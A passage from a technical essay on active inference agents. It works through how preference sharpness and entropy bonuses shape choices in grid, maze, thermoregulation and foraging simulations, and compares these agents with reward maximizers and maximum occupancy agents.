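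The preference distribution was uniform over all combinations of location and energy, except that it gave a very low probability to having no energy. An agent that matched its visits to this distribution would roam over the whole grid. But when policy precision was high, the agent went to one food source and stayed there.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote then varied the precision. At a precision of 0.5, the agent visited both sources in at least 80 percent of episodes and typically covered 22 or 23 of the 25 cells, but survived for 539 steps on average. At 2.5, it reached the second source in 5 percent of episodes. At 10, it spent 99.8 percent of its time at a single source and survived for 4,883 steps. As precision rose from 0.5 to 10, the entropy of the visited cells fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, compared with 3.2 for perfectly even visits.

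The last 0.7 nats of entropy probably don't come from roaming. An agent that spends 99.8 percent of its time on one cell has an entropy close to zero within each episode. But if half the episodes end at one source and half at the other, pooling them gives ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A map of all the episodes together would show two popular corners, although hardly any agent used both.

In the grid, as with the deer when it scores one plan at a time, the spread depends on precision and disappears when the agent reliably takes the best action. But the grid results don't isolate the risk term, because ambiguity also contributes. Away from the food, the agent's readings of both sources are random. Standing on a source makes one of the readings reliable, so ambiguity is 0.693 nats lower at every step the agent spends there.

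Risk also favours staying at a source, although one might expect its entropy bonus to make the agent travel. The agent can predict exactly where each move will take it, so a flat preference over cells gives it no bonus for visiting a variety of them. Its energy is less predictable. In the main version of the simulation, a source has an 80 percent chance of remaining full or empty from one step to the next, so an agent that stays there and can see the source's current state faces an 80/20 gamble over how much energy it will have. That gamble has an entropy of 0.5 nats, which lowers the risk by the same amount compared with a step onto an ordinary cell.

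### Maximizing the variety of paths

The simulation compared this agent with one based on the maximum occupancy principle, a theory of motivation in which agents have no preferences over outcomes and try to keep their future paths of actions and states as varied as possible. In general, such an agent maximizes the entropy of its actions plus a weighted entropy of the resulting states, summed over the future with later steps counting for less. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the weight on states to zero, so their agent valued only variety in its own actions. It still had a reason to eat, because a dead agent can only stay where it is, so its actions have zero entropy from then on. The agent wandered freely when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less.

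The two agents are easiest to compare at a precision of 0.8, where they chose actions with similar randomness and lived for similar lengths of time. The active inference agent travelled between the food sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, while the occupancy agent did so 13.3 times. The active inference agent also spent more of its time standing on a source (41 percent, compared with 26 percent) and less of it at least two steps away from food (22 percent, compared with 42 percent). It travelled between the sources less often than the occupancy agent at every precision. Agents whose choices are similarly random can therefore move quite differently, depending on what they value.

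Alex Kiefer argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that active inference and the maximum occupancy principle are closer than they appear, because both describe agents that maximize entropy under a constraint that keeps them alive. In active inference the constraint is explicit, as a preference distribution or a model of the conditions in which the agent can persist. In the maximum occupancy principle it is implicit in the assumption that death leaves the agent with no further options.

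Kiefer also responds to an objection from the researchers who proposed the maximum occupancy principle. They had argued that expected free energy contains no term for varied actions, so an agent that minimizes it settles on one plan. Kiefer points to a related quantity, the generalized free energy, which does contain such a term:

generalized free energy = average G of the plans − entropy of the choice among plans.

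Minimizing this quantity gives the softmax rule with γ at 1. When the deer has one certain plan per site, the quantity equals the KL divergence of its choice probabilities from C, so choosing the sites with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is optimal. With this objective, a theorist can say that the agent matches its preferences by design instead of through noise in the choice rule. But the additional entropy rewards variety among plans even when they lead to the same outcome, so the deer with three paths to the roadside would again go there too often.

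The simulated agent on the grid doesn't test this version. It sampled its actions with a softmax, but it evaluated later steps by averaging their expected free energy, without counting the entropy of its future choices as a benefit. The occupancy agent did count that entropy. An active inference agent that planned with the generalized free energy might travel more.

Kiefer criticises earlier experiments on the maximum occupancy principle because the agents could see everything, so ambiguity played no part, and because the objective included only the entropy of actions. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote addressed the first problem by hiding the state of the food, but their occupancy agent's objective still leaves out the entropy of states.

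Kiefer's deeper criticism is that an agent that simply maximized entropy should favour death, since a body that dies and decomposes moves towards higher entropy. The occupancy agent avoids death only because the modeller represents it as a state with a single available action. The active inference agent depends on a similar choice. Its preference distribution implies a penalty of about 1,382 for dying, summed over all the later steps it would spend dead. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100 instead, because at 1,382 the agent survived much longer but became nearly deterministic whenever its energy was low. With a penalty of zero and a precision below about 2.5, it rated being almost starved as better than being full. The penalty made little difference at high precision, so the agent's preference for a single food source doesn't depend on it, but its wandering at low precision does.

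## Do sharp preferences turn the agent into a maximizer?

An agent that minimizes risk differs from an expected utility maximizer only in its entropy bonus. The bonus matters less as preferences become sharper, so a sharp enough preference distribution might turn the agent into an ordinary maximizer. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proves a version of this, but only under conditions that many working agents don't meet.

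The proof starts with a reward R for each state and builds the preference distribution

C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR(s′)),

where the sum runs over all the states, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the deer's rewards are the logarithms of its original preferences, so that β = 1 gives back 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 2 the preferences become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and with β = 10 the orchard has a probability of 0.999. Raising the policy precision γ had the same effect on the deer's choices among certain plans, but β also changes how the deer ranks uncertain ones. At β = 1 it prefers a coin flip between the orchard and the meadow to a certain trip to the orchard. Above β = 2 it prefers the certain trip.

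Apart from a constant that is the same for every plan, risk equals −βE[R] − H[Q]. The first term is proportional to β, while the entropy of N outcomes never exceeds ln N. As β goes to infinity, any difference in expected reward outweighs any difference in entropy, so a plan that minimizes risk also maximizes expected reward. The agent still uses entropy to choose between plans with the same expected reward, so however large β is, it prefers a coin flip between two equally good outcomes to either one for certain.

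The limit also holds when the agent cannot see the state directly, because ambiguity doesn't grow with β either. Among tied plans, the agent then chooses the one with the highest entropy of future states minus ambiguity, which is the plan it expects to give the most informative observations.

### How quickly the difference disappears

A short calculation limits how much reward the agent can give up at a finite β. Let A be the plan with the lowest risk and B the plan with the highest expected reward. Since A's risk is no higher than B's,

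βE_A[R] + H_A ≥ βE_B[R] + H_B,

and therefore

E_B[R] − E_A[R] ≤ (H_A − H_B)/β ≤ ln N / β.

With three feeding sites and β = 10, the deer gives up at most 0.11 units of expected reward. If the outcomes are sequences of states, N is the number of possible sequences, so the bound grows in proportion to sequence length.

Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 1 or flip a coin between rewards of 1 and 0.9. The flip lowers the expected reward by 0.05 but adds an entropy bonus of ln 2. The agent prefers the flip only if 0.05β is less than ln 2, so β must be below ln 2 / 0.05, or about 13.9. At that value, flipping gives up exactly ln 2 / β in expected reward, so no tighter bound on the loss could hold in every case.

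The table shows how much expected reward the agent loses when the coin flip is the only alternative to the certain reward, and when it can choose any lottery over the two rewards.

| Preference sharpness, β | Upper bound, ln 2 / β | Loss with only the coin flip available | Loss with any lottery available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.05 | 0.0269 |
| 20 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.0119 |
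| 50 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.000005 |

An agent with a limited list of plans maximizes exactly once β exceeds ln N divided by the gap in expected reward between the best plan and the next best. An agent that can choose any lottery never maximizes exactly, because it picks C itself, but the probability of the worse reward shrinks exponentially as β grows.

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. The error that an entropy bonus introduces falls exponentially as the bonus gets weaker, while earlier estimates had it falling only in proportion to the bonus's strength. These bonuses normally reward varied actions rather than varied outcomes, so the result doesn't apply directly here. But it suggests that bounds like ln N / β describe the worst case and that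 the loss is often much smaller.

### Fixed plans and responsive ones

Standard active inference scores only fixed sequences of actions, and the best of these can be worse than a strategy that responds to events.

Suppose the deer can walk to a meadow, where feeding gives a reward of 0.7, or swim across a river to grass that gives a reward of 1. The current is equally likely to carry it to either of two landing places, one south of the grass and the other north of it. "Swim, then go north" and "swim, then go south" each have an expected reward of 0.5, so a deer with very sharp preferences walks to the meadow. But if it swam across, it could see where it had landed and walk to the grass, getting a reward of 1 every time.

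Raising β doesn't solve this problem. The bound of ln N / β compares the deer only with the best fixed plan, so the deer still loses 0.3 however sharp its preferences are. Sharper preferences can even make it worse off. Swimming has an entropy bonus of 0.693, which happens to favour the option a deer with more foresight would choose. If β is below about 3.5, this bonus is enough to make the deer swim, and it then scores its plans again on the far bank and walks to the grass.

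*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* therefore limits its guarantee that the standard scheme is optimal to agents that plan one step ahead. The standard agent adds up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with a given action, including plans it would later have good reason to abandon. At moderate values of β, an action that opens up many fair plans can beat one that leads to a single excellent plan. As β goes to infinity, the best fixed plan dominates the sum, but the deer still won't swim, because a fixed plan can't respond to what the deer finds along the way. If every move has a predictable result, the agent doesn't need to respond to anything new, and with sharp enough preferences it maximizes over longer periods too.

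Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, introduced a recursive scheme that removes this limitation. The name comes from economics, where a sophisticated agent has beliefs about beliefs, either its own or someone else's. When the agent can see the state, the score of an action a in state s is

G(a | s) = KL[Q(s′ | a, s) ‖ C(s′)] + E[ min G(a′ | s′) ].

The left-hand term is the risk of the next step. The right-hand term is the score of the best next action a′, averaged over the states s′ the agent might reach. The deer first works out what it would do at each landing place, finds that it could reach the grass from either, and decides to swim.

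This recursive procedure resembles backward induction, which solves the last decision first and then works back to the present. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proves that the two coincide as β grows without limit, so the agent maximizes expected reward over any finite number of steps. The agent again breaks ties in favour of higher entropy.

Friston and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a game much like the T-shaped maze: a middle arm reveals which of two outer arms holds the reward, but a player who has chosen an outer arm cannot switch. They say the game is designed to confound agents based on Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. That is true only of sequences fixed in advance. A reward maximizer that planned recursively would check the middle arm and then choose the better side. A standard active inference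 agent also checks the middle arm, but only for the information. If checking carried a small fee, a standard agent with sharp enough preferences would stop checking, because the weight of the fee grows with β and the information bonus does not.

The theorems assume that the agent already knows the rewards and how its actions change the world. When it cannot see the state, its inferences must also be exact. Practical versions of sophisticated inference only approximate this. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) describes a search that abandons a branch once the probability of an action falls below a threshold such as 1/16. This saves a lot of computation but could discard an action whose reward comes late.

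### The unit of reward matters

Changing the unit of reward rescales the utilities, which affects an agent that matches a distribution but not an expected utility maximizer. Multiplying the rewards by 100 has the same effect as multiplying β by 100. Suppose the rewards in the coin-flip example are in dollars and β is 1. The agent would rather flip a coin between $1 and 90 cents than take $1 for certain. If a programmer enters the rewards in cents instead, as 100 and 90, and leaves β at 1, the agent takes the certain dollar. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because the constant cancels out when the probabilities are made to add up to one.

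The same β can therefore make an agent's preferences look soft in one decision and sharp in another. With β at 1 per dollar, the agent may choose the worse option when the difference is ten cents, but it behaves like a maximizer when $1,000 is at stake, as in the T-shaped maze.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026) argue in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* that active inference removes the need to tune how much an agent values information. Expected free energy gives information gain a weight, β, of 1, provided that information gain and reward are both in nats. But their agents treat one point of reward as one nat, which amounts to choosing a value for β. Doubling every reward and cost would have the same effect as halving β.

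Their experiments varied the weight from 0.01 to 200, equivalent to varying β from 100 down to 0.005. In one task, an agent had to find the one arm out of four that gave 10 points; the others gave 1. The agent lost half a point for each inspection, and inspections were right 80 percent of the time. The agents planned recursively but looked only two steps ahead.

| Weight on information | Equivalent β | Inspections | Best arm chosen | Average reward |
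|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 3.24 | 69.6% | 5.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.16 | 87.3% | 6.27 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 12.41 | 99.8% | 3.78 |

The agent with a weight of 100 inspected the arms so often that it lost more by inspecting than it gained from better choices. The agent with a weight of zero, whose objective was reward alone, also earned less than the agent with a weight of 1. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the agent plans to the end. These agents didn't plan that far ahead, and the information bonus made up for some of the missing foresight, as the entropy bonus did for the swimming deer.

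The advantage disappeared in a simpler task with a reward of 1 for a right answer, a penalty of 1 for a wrong one and a longer planning horizon. The agent with a weight of 1 earned 0.39 on average, while the agent that maximized only reward earned 0.49. Cooper and Velasquez attribute this to the penalty being no larger than the reward. But multiplying every reward and penalty by 100 would leave the ratio of penalty to reward unchanged and make the information bonus almost irrelevant, so the ratio cannot be the whole explanation. Cooper and Velasquez also generated 100 random two-state environments. A weight of 1 was close to the best choice in 9 percent of them when the agent looked one step ahead and in 32 percent when it looked three steps ahead.

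### Outcomes with zero probability

At any finite β, exp(βR) is greater than zero, so every outcome has some probability under C. In the limit, only the best outcomes do. An agent given this limiting C from the start often couldn't choose between plans, because any chance of an outcome with zero probability under C makes a plan's risk infinite. If C put all the probability on the orchard, the deer would rate a plan that reached it 99 percent of the time no better than one that reached it 1 percent of the time. The theorem avoids this problem by using the agent's choices at each finite β and following them as β grows.

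A programmer can instead give unwanted outcomes a tiny probability. An outcome with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ under C has a surprisal of 36.8 nats, so a 1 percent chance of it lowers the agent's expected utility by about 0.37 nats and a 50 percent chance by about 18.4. The agent can then compare plans with different chances of a bad outcome.

*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* treats punishments as constraints, which specify states the agent never occupies, and describes this as qualitatively different from a negative reward. The two do differ in this way if the agent's preference distribution gives those states a probability of exactly zero. This violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, under which a small enough chance of a terrible outcome is acceptable in return for an improvement elsewhere. The agent rejects any plan that might break the constraint, so it needs at least one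 plan with no chance of breaking it. If the probability is tiny but not zero, the constraint works like a large negative reward.

### Hard and soft goals in a small maze

Torresan and colleagues tested what happens when an agent with sharp preferences still has to learn what its actions do. Their agents started in the top left corner of a 3 by 3 grid of tiles, and the goal was in the bottom right. Some agents had a "hard" goal, meaning a preference distribution with almost all its probability on one tile. The others had a "soft" goal, which spread the probability according to each tile's distance from the goal. Half the agents of each kind also had intermediate goals, with a different preferred tile at each step along a route.

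Each of the four groups had ten agents, and each agent played 200 episodes of five time steps. Six of the 256 possible sequences of four moves led to the goal.

All agents with hard intermediate goals reached the final goal in every episode from the eighth on. With soft intermediate goals, the success rate fell below 100 percent in several episodes even after the main learning phase. Without intermediate goals, both groups learned more slowly and did much worse for a while around episode 50. After that, at least 60 percent of the agents reached the goal in most episodes.

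Over the whole experiment, the agents without intermediate goals were at the goal 15 percent of the time when it was soft and 14.2 percent when it was hard. They needed four moves to reach it, so they could be there only in the last of the five steps, or at most 20 percent of the time. The figures seem to be shares of all time steps, which would mean the agents reached the goal in about 75 percent of episodes when it was soft and 71 percent when it was hard.

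Sharp preferences didn't guarantee success, partly because of the entropy bonus. An agent that has rarely tried a plan doesn't know where it leads, so its predicted distribution is spread out, which lowers the plan's risk.

Suppose a hard preference distribution gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. A familiar plan that is certain to succeed spends three steps on other tiles before it reaches the goal, so its total risk is 13.9. If the agent thinks an untried plan is equally likely to put it on any tile at each step, that plan's total risk is only 7.6. With hard intermediate goals, the familiar plan lands on the preferred tile at every step, and its total risk is 0.3.

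Much sharper preferences would correct the ranking in this example. If each unwanted tile had a probability below about one in seven million, the familiar plan would have the lower risk. Torresan and colleagues instead suggest making the goal softer, which also reduces the advantage of unfamiliar plans. Trying an unfamiliar plan has some benefit, since the agent learns where it leads. The agents in the experiment often reached the goal even when they overrated a failing plan, because they added up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended each move.

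Agents with intermediate goals learned less about how their moves worked, whereas agents without them eventually discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents without intermediate goals might cope better if something blocked a route, but they didn't test this.

A survival simulation in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) produced a similar narrowing of experience. Agents that committed to relieving one bodily need visited fewer bodily states and learned less about the rest. This change to their preferences helped in the original layouts where the unmodified agent struggled, but reduced survival where it already coped. It didn't help in additional layouts designed to be difficult.

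The grid experiment was too small to show how reward depends on β in general. It compared two preference distributions that differed in shape as well as sharpness, since the soft one also told the agent which tiles were closer to the goal. A difference of 0.8 percentage points between two groups of ten agents could easily be due to chance. The moves also had predictable results, so an agent that already knew the maze would have faced no lotteries and could have gone straight to the most preferred tile with either kind of goal. The experiment does show that hard goals alone don't make an agent reliable while it is still learning. The agents with hard intermediate goals had a perfect record, but this shows mainly that they could follow a route the experimenters had written into their preferences.

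## Does a preferred range make the agent stop at good enough?

Sharp preferences bring an agent close to maximizing, so an agent that settles for good enough is more likely to have broad ones. Two shapes look promising for this. A bell curve around a set point, such as a body temperature of 37°C, makes small deviations nearly as good as the set point itself. A plateau gives all states in an acceptable range the same probability and states outside it very little.

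### A set point for steadiness

Suppose an animal's preference distribution for its body temperature is a normal distribution with a mean of 37°C and a standard deviation, c, of 0.5°C. Each of its plans leads to a normal predicted distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The expected utility and the entropy are then

E_Q[ln C] = −ln(c√(2π)) − (σ² + (m − 37)²) / (2c²),
H[Q] = ln(σ√(2π)) + ½,

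and subtracting both from zero gives

risk = ln(c/σ) + (σ² + (m − 37)²) / (2c²) − ½.

The middle term grows when the average temperature is wrong or the spread is wide, while the logarithm grows as the spread shrinks. The table compares three plans that keep the average at exactly 37°C.

| Spread of temperature, σ (°C) | Expected utility | Entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.88 | 1.13 |
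| 0.5 | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −2.23 | 1.42 | 0.81 |

(The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative.) An expected utility maximizer with the same preferences would choose the tightest control available, ideally with no spread. The agent that minimizes risk prefers a spread of a full degree to one of a tenth of a degree, although the wider spread puts its temperature more than two degrees away from 37°C about 5 percent of the time. It would even rather average 37.7°C with a spread of 0.5, which has a risk of 0.98, than stay within a few tenths of a degree of 37°C.

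This isn't satisficing, because a satisficer would accept the steady plan as well as the loose one. The agent in effect has two set points, one for its average temperature and one for how much the temperature varies, and it penalizes deviation from either. It also doesn't settle for an average near 37°C. With a spread of 0.5, an average of 37.1°C has a risk of 0.02, and the agent would correct the 0.1°C error if it could.

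A designer who wants tighter control can narrow the bell curve, but its width sets both how much variation the agent wants and how much an error in the average matters. If c were 0.1, an average half a degree off would add 12.5 nats of risk instead of 0.5.

The formula cannot compare plans that fix the temperature exactly, because every such plan has infinite risk. Rounding the temperature makes the risk finite. A guaranteed 37.0°C has a risk of about 2.5 if the animal distinguishes temperatures to the nearest tenth of a degree, and 4.8 if it distinguishes them to the nearest hundredth. Among plans with certain outcomes, the one closest to 37°C still has the lowest risk. The spread in the formula measures the agent's uncertainty about its temperature at a given moment, so a body that warms and cools on a predictable daily schedule gets no entropy bonus for doing so.

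### A bad thermometer is no substitute

Risk penalizes very steady control, but ambiguity can cancel that penalty. Suppose two plans both hold the animal at exactly 37°C, but its sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1°C under one plan and 0.5°C under the other. If the animal has preferences over its readings, the risks are 1.13 and 0, as in the table. The ambiguity is the entropy of the errors, which is −0.88 for the accurate sensor and 0.73 for the poor one. Expected free energy is therefore 0.25 for the accurate sensor and 0.73 for the poor one, so the animal prefers the steadier readings. When all the variation in the readings is sensor noise, ambiguity cancels the penalty completely and only the expected utility remains.

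Real variation in the body still earns the bonus. If every plan uses the same sensor, ambiguity is the same for all of them and doesn't affect their ranking, so the animal still wants its readings to have a spread of 0.5. The squares of independent spreads add, so with sensor errors of 0.3, the best spread for the body itself is 0.4 (0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5²). With errors of 0.5 or more, the animal should hold its temperature as steady as it can. A worse sensor thus leads to tighter control. This odd result disappears if the preferences are over the body's true temperature, because the best true spread is then 0.5 with any sensor. When the agent can see the state directly, nothing cancels the penalty.

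### Do animals want slack?

Real animals do let their body temperature vary. *Heterothermy as a mechanism to offset energetic costs* describes mammals that relax their temperature control when energy is short, and notes that biologists increasingly see such variation as normal. *Endotherms trade body temperature regulation for the stress response* (Tabh, Hartjes and Burness, 2023) combines more than 60 years of published data on 24 species of animals that generate their own heat. When these animals faced a threat unrelated to temperature, such as contact with people or a social rival, their bodies cooled in cold surroundings and warmed in hot ones. The effect was strongest in species that used a lot of energy to regulate their temperature and had little to spare. The researchers estimate that the looser control saved 5 percent of resting energy use on average, and up to 24 percent.

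A maximizer would do the same if heating and cooling took energy or water. The entropy bonus predicts that an animal should let its temperature vary somewhat even when holding it steady takes neither. *Variation in reproductive investment increases body temperature amplitude in a temperate passerine* reports that birds and mammals lower their temperature less at night when food is plentiful and the weather mild, and that they overheat less when water is available. They control their temperature more tightly as doing so becomes easier, which is evidence against this prediction and suggests that deviations are harmful in themselves. This doesn't rule out a small preferred spread, since control always takes some energy or water. Much of the evidence also concerns shifts in the average temperature rather than random variation around it.

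Heart rate seems to offer better support, since *The trajectory of life* treats high variability in the time between heartbeats as a sign of health and adaptability, but this variability can be the means of keeping blood pressure steady. The heart speeds up and slows down partly to correct changes in blood pressure, a reflex that *Integrated use of biofeedback and neurofeedback techniques in treating pathological conditions* describes, much as a heater switches on and off to keep a room at a steady temperature. *A quantitative model of relation between respiratory-related blood pressure fluctuations* points out that the risk of organ damage is higher when blood pressure itself varies more.

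*Linear and Nonlinear Heart Rate Variability Indexes in Clinical Practice* includes a hypothesis that both too little and too much variation are signs of illness, which comes closer to a preferred spread. But a link between variation and health doesn't show that an animal acts to keep its variation up.

### A plateau of acceptable states

Human temperature control has something like a plateau. Within a narrow range of core temperatures, usually 0.2 to 0.4°C wide, the body neither sweats nor shivers, and the blood vessels in the skin don't constrict to save heat, according to *Novel ultrashort-acting benzodiazepine remimazolam lowers shivering threshold in rabbits*. *Diurnal variation in the core interthreshold zone* reports individual ranges from zero to about 0.6°C in ten people tested at three times in one day. The plateau could exist because every temperature inside it is equally good.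 It could also exist because small errors aren't worth the energy it takes to correct them, in which case the body is balancing accuracy against energy use.

Gottwald and Braun suggest that a broad preference distribution might describe a satisficing decision-maker who accepts a wide range of outcomes. To test this idea, suppose an agent can be in any of 100 states, 10 of them acceptable. The acceptable states share 99 percent of the preference equally, and the other 90 share the remaining 1 percent.

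If the outcome of every plan is certain, the agent behaves like a satisficer. Each acceptable state has a risk of −ln 0.099, or 2.31, and each unacceptable one has a risk of 9.10. The agent takes any plan that ends in the range and has no reason to look for another. An expected utility maximizer with these preferences would do the same, because it would value all states in the range equally.

The two agents come apart when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one plan keeps the agent in a single acceptable state for certain. Another makes it wander, so that it is equally likely to be in any of the acceptable states, but 10 percent of the time it ends up outside the range, equally likely in any of the 90 bad states. The wandering plan's risk is

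0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) = 0.14,

compared with 2.31 for the plan that never fails. The agent chooses the plan that fails one time in ten. The maximizer would reject it, because its expected utility is −2.99 and that of the safe plan is −2.31.

Most of the wandering plan's advantage comes from its variety within the range. If the agent could wander without ever leaving the range, the risk would be only 0.01, but it would still prefer to leave the range 1 percent of the time, because that matches its preferences exactly. A designer who writes "99 percent" to mean "nearly always" has therefore given the agent a target failure rate of 1 percent.

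Making failure less acceptable eventually reverses the choice. Let ε be the total preference for the 90 bad states. When ε is tiny, the agent prefers the safe plan only if

0.1 ln(1/ε) > ln 10 + 0.325,

where 0.325 is the entropy of a gamble with a 10 percent chance of failure. The solution is ε below about 4 × 10⁻¹², or four in a trillion. In terms of preference sharpness, if each bad state has one unit less reward than each good one, β must exceed 28.5.

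The less often the wandering plan fails, the smaller ε must be for the agent to choose the safe plan. If the wandering plan fails 1 percent of the time, ε must be below about 10⁻¹⁰². If a programmer sets ε to 10⁻¹⁶, the agent accepts failure rates of up to about 7 percent in return for the variety.

These results depend on whether the agent can see its state and whether the wandering is part of a single plan. If all the agent's available plans have guaranteed outcomes, it stays in the range and never fails.

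Gottwald and Braun ask whether an agent should match its preference distribution or need only choose actions that lead to outcomes with a high preferred probability. The plateau produces something like satisficing only under the second approach, which expected utility theory also takes.

### Reward maximizers regulate too

An agent that corrects deviations from a set point may be maximizing reward rather than minimizing a divergence. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) built an agent that maximizes reward and regulates its body as a result. The agent's drive measures how far its internal state is from the set point, and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive. Food is therefore rewarding when the agent is hungry and punishing when it has eaten too much.

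The agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor δ that makes later rewards count for less. For any path that ends at the set point,

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − δ) × discounted sum of later drives,

where D₀ is the starting drive. Since D₀ is fixed and δ is less than 1, the path with the most reward is also the one with the smallest total deviation.

The discount is essential to the proof. Suppose a body starts two degrees too cold and can change by one degree per step. If it warms up directly, its rewards are 1 and 1. If it first cools by another degree, they are −1, 1, 1 and 1. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the rewards total 1.90 for the direct route and 1.44 for the detour. Without discounting, both total 2, because warming back up regains the reward lost by cooling. The agent would then have no reason to avoid a dangerous detour.

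Keramati and Gutkin connect their theory to active inference by treating the drive D as surprisal, so the probability of an internal state is proportional to exp(−D). In the temperature example, a drive of (T − 37)²/(2c²) corresponds to the bell curve with standard deviation c. Their agent therefore maximizes a discounted version of the expected utility ln C, without an entropy bonus. This agent and the risk minimizer can share a preference distribution and correct the same deviations, but their objectives favor different amounts of variation.

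In one of their simulations, an agent could spend its time in either of two compartments. Average energy intake matched energy use in both, but intake varied more in one. The agent learned to prefer the less variable compartment, because a few large deviations are worse than many small ones. A risk minimizer would instead choose the compartment whose predicted spread was closer to the spread it preferred, which could be the more variable one.

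The agent can also act before anything is wrong. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, animals received a signal before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the signal came without the injection, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learned the same response because warming up in advance reduced its total deviation. An observer who saw only the ninth day might conclude that the animal regulated its temperature poorly.

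In another simulation, the agent received an extra reward for tasty food regardless of hunger. It ate past its original set point and then kept its internal state at the new, higher level. When drive equals the squared deviation from the set point, the extra reward has exactly the same effect as moving the set point. Steady regulation around a value therefore doesn't show that the value is the body's physiological ideal, let alone that the agent is content with it.

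Keramati and Gutkin propose an experiment that could distinguish an agent aiming for a set point from one only trying to stay above a threshold. For an hour, an animal gets 1 gram of food each time it presses a lever. After that, each press delivers only an eighth of a gram. An animal that responds whenever it falls below a threshold should switch directly to pressing at a faster, steady rate. One that aims for the set point should wait as long as usual after its last large portion, find the next portion too small, and press several times in quick succession to make up the difference. This burst would be evidence against a simple threshold, but a maximizer and a risk minimizer might both produce it.

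### Active inference agents with bodies

Simulations of active inference have produced regulation in several ways, some of which don't involve expected free energy. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, describe a series of simulations of body temperature control by Tschantz and colleagues. In the simplest version, the agent reacted to the difference between its set point and its current reading. In the second, the agent adjusted its set point based on what it inferred about its surroundings, so it could act before its temperature changed. The third added a planner that chose actions by predicting how far the temperature would depart from the preferred value.

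The reflexes in the first version don't favour variation, because they reduce the surprisal of the present reading, which is lowest at the peak of the bell curve. The penalty on very steady control can arise only once the agent plans with expected free energy, which scores a predicted distribution.

Anticipatory control of this kind is called allostasis. Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues (2016), in *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, treat set points as prior beliefs and allostasis as a change in those beliefs. A threatened animal may temporarily raise its set point for blood pressure to prepare for a fight, which protects the more important goal of staying intact. Its blood pressure then varies widely over the day, even if the animal controls it tightly at every moment.

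In the temperature simulations, when the agent had too little confidence in its set point relative to its sensory signals, it revised its belief about what its temperature should be instead of changing its temperature. Whyte and colleagues describe this as a failure of regulation. It might pass for satisficing because it resembles a person lowering their standards to fit their circumstances, but the agent had no fixed threshold that its temperature met.

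In *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework*, Khan and Lowe (2024) simulated an agent that comes closer to satisficing. It had two needs, energy and company, each measured from 0 to 1 with a set point that started at 0.7. Both levels fell by 0.03 at every step, and the agent died if its energy reached zero. When food was present, eating raised energy by 0.4, and when a friend was present, playing raised company by 0.4. Food and a friend each had a 20 percent chance of appearing at each step, which rose to 100 percent on the step after the agent chose to explore.

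The agent could not sense its exact levels. It received a "tummy rumble" when energy was below its set point and a loneliness signal when company was below its own, and it preferred to receive neither. An energy level of 0.71 therefore produced the same signals as a level of 1, although the lower level would drop below the set point at the next step and the higher one would last for ten steps. The threshold comes from the sensors Khan and Lowe gave the agent, so an expected utility maximizer with the same sensors and preferences could not tell the two levels apart either.

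Khan and Lowe then added a simulated stress hormone, cortisol. The agent released it in response to changes in surprisal and to its uncertainty over which action was best, and the hormone adjusted the energy set point and how fast the agent learned. The researchers report that this improved the agent's long-term regulation. The agent's threshold for good enough therefore moved with its recent experience.

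The forager in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* could die from a lack of food, water or oxygen. It lived on a 6 by 6 grid with one food tile and one water tile, and its food and water levels fell by one at each step. Drinking restored a third of the thirst range, but the agent's oxygen fell by two levels per step in the water and rose by only one per step on land. It planned three steps ahead using expected free energy.

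Four versions of the agent played on 11 layouts. The basic version had fixed preferences for food and water and equally reliable signals for all three needs. The second received clearer signals about its most urgent need and less clear signals about the others. In the third, the preference for food or water grew stronger the more the agent lacked it. The fourth combined both changes.

| Version | Share of the 120 steps survived |
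|---|---|
| Basic | 56% |
| Clearer signals | 83% |
| Preferences that follow need | 67% |
| Both | 94% |

When preferences that follow need were the only change, the gain was uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 27. But this version kept its most endangered need further from the lethal limit, by about 5 percent of that need's range, and the combined version did so by 11 percent. Clearer signals alone made little difference to that distance. The agent with clearer signals lived longer mainly because it tracked its condition more accurately rather than because it kept larger reserves.

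In this simulation, the agent seeks water less after a drink because a rule changes its preferences as its body changes. This looks like stopping at good enough, but Keramati and Gutkin's reward maximizer also seeks water less after drinking, for much the same reason. All four foragers used the same expected free energy, including its bonus for information, and none maximized expected utility alone, so the experiment can't show how much that bonus helped keep them alive.

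## Do people choose as if matching a distribution?

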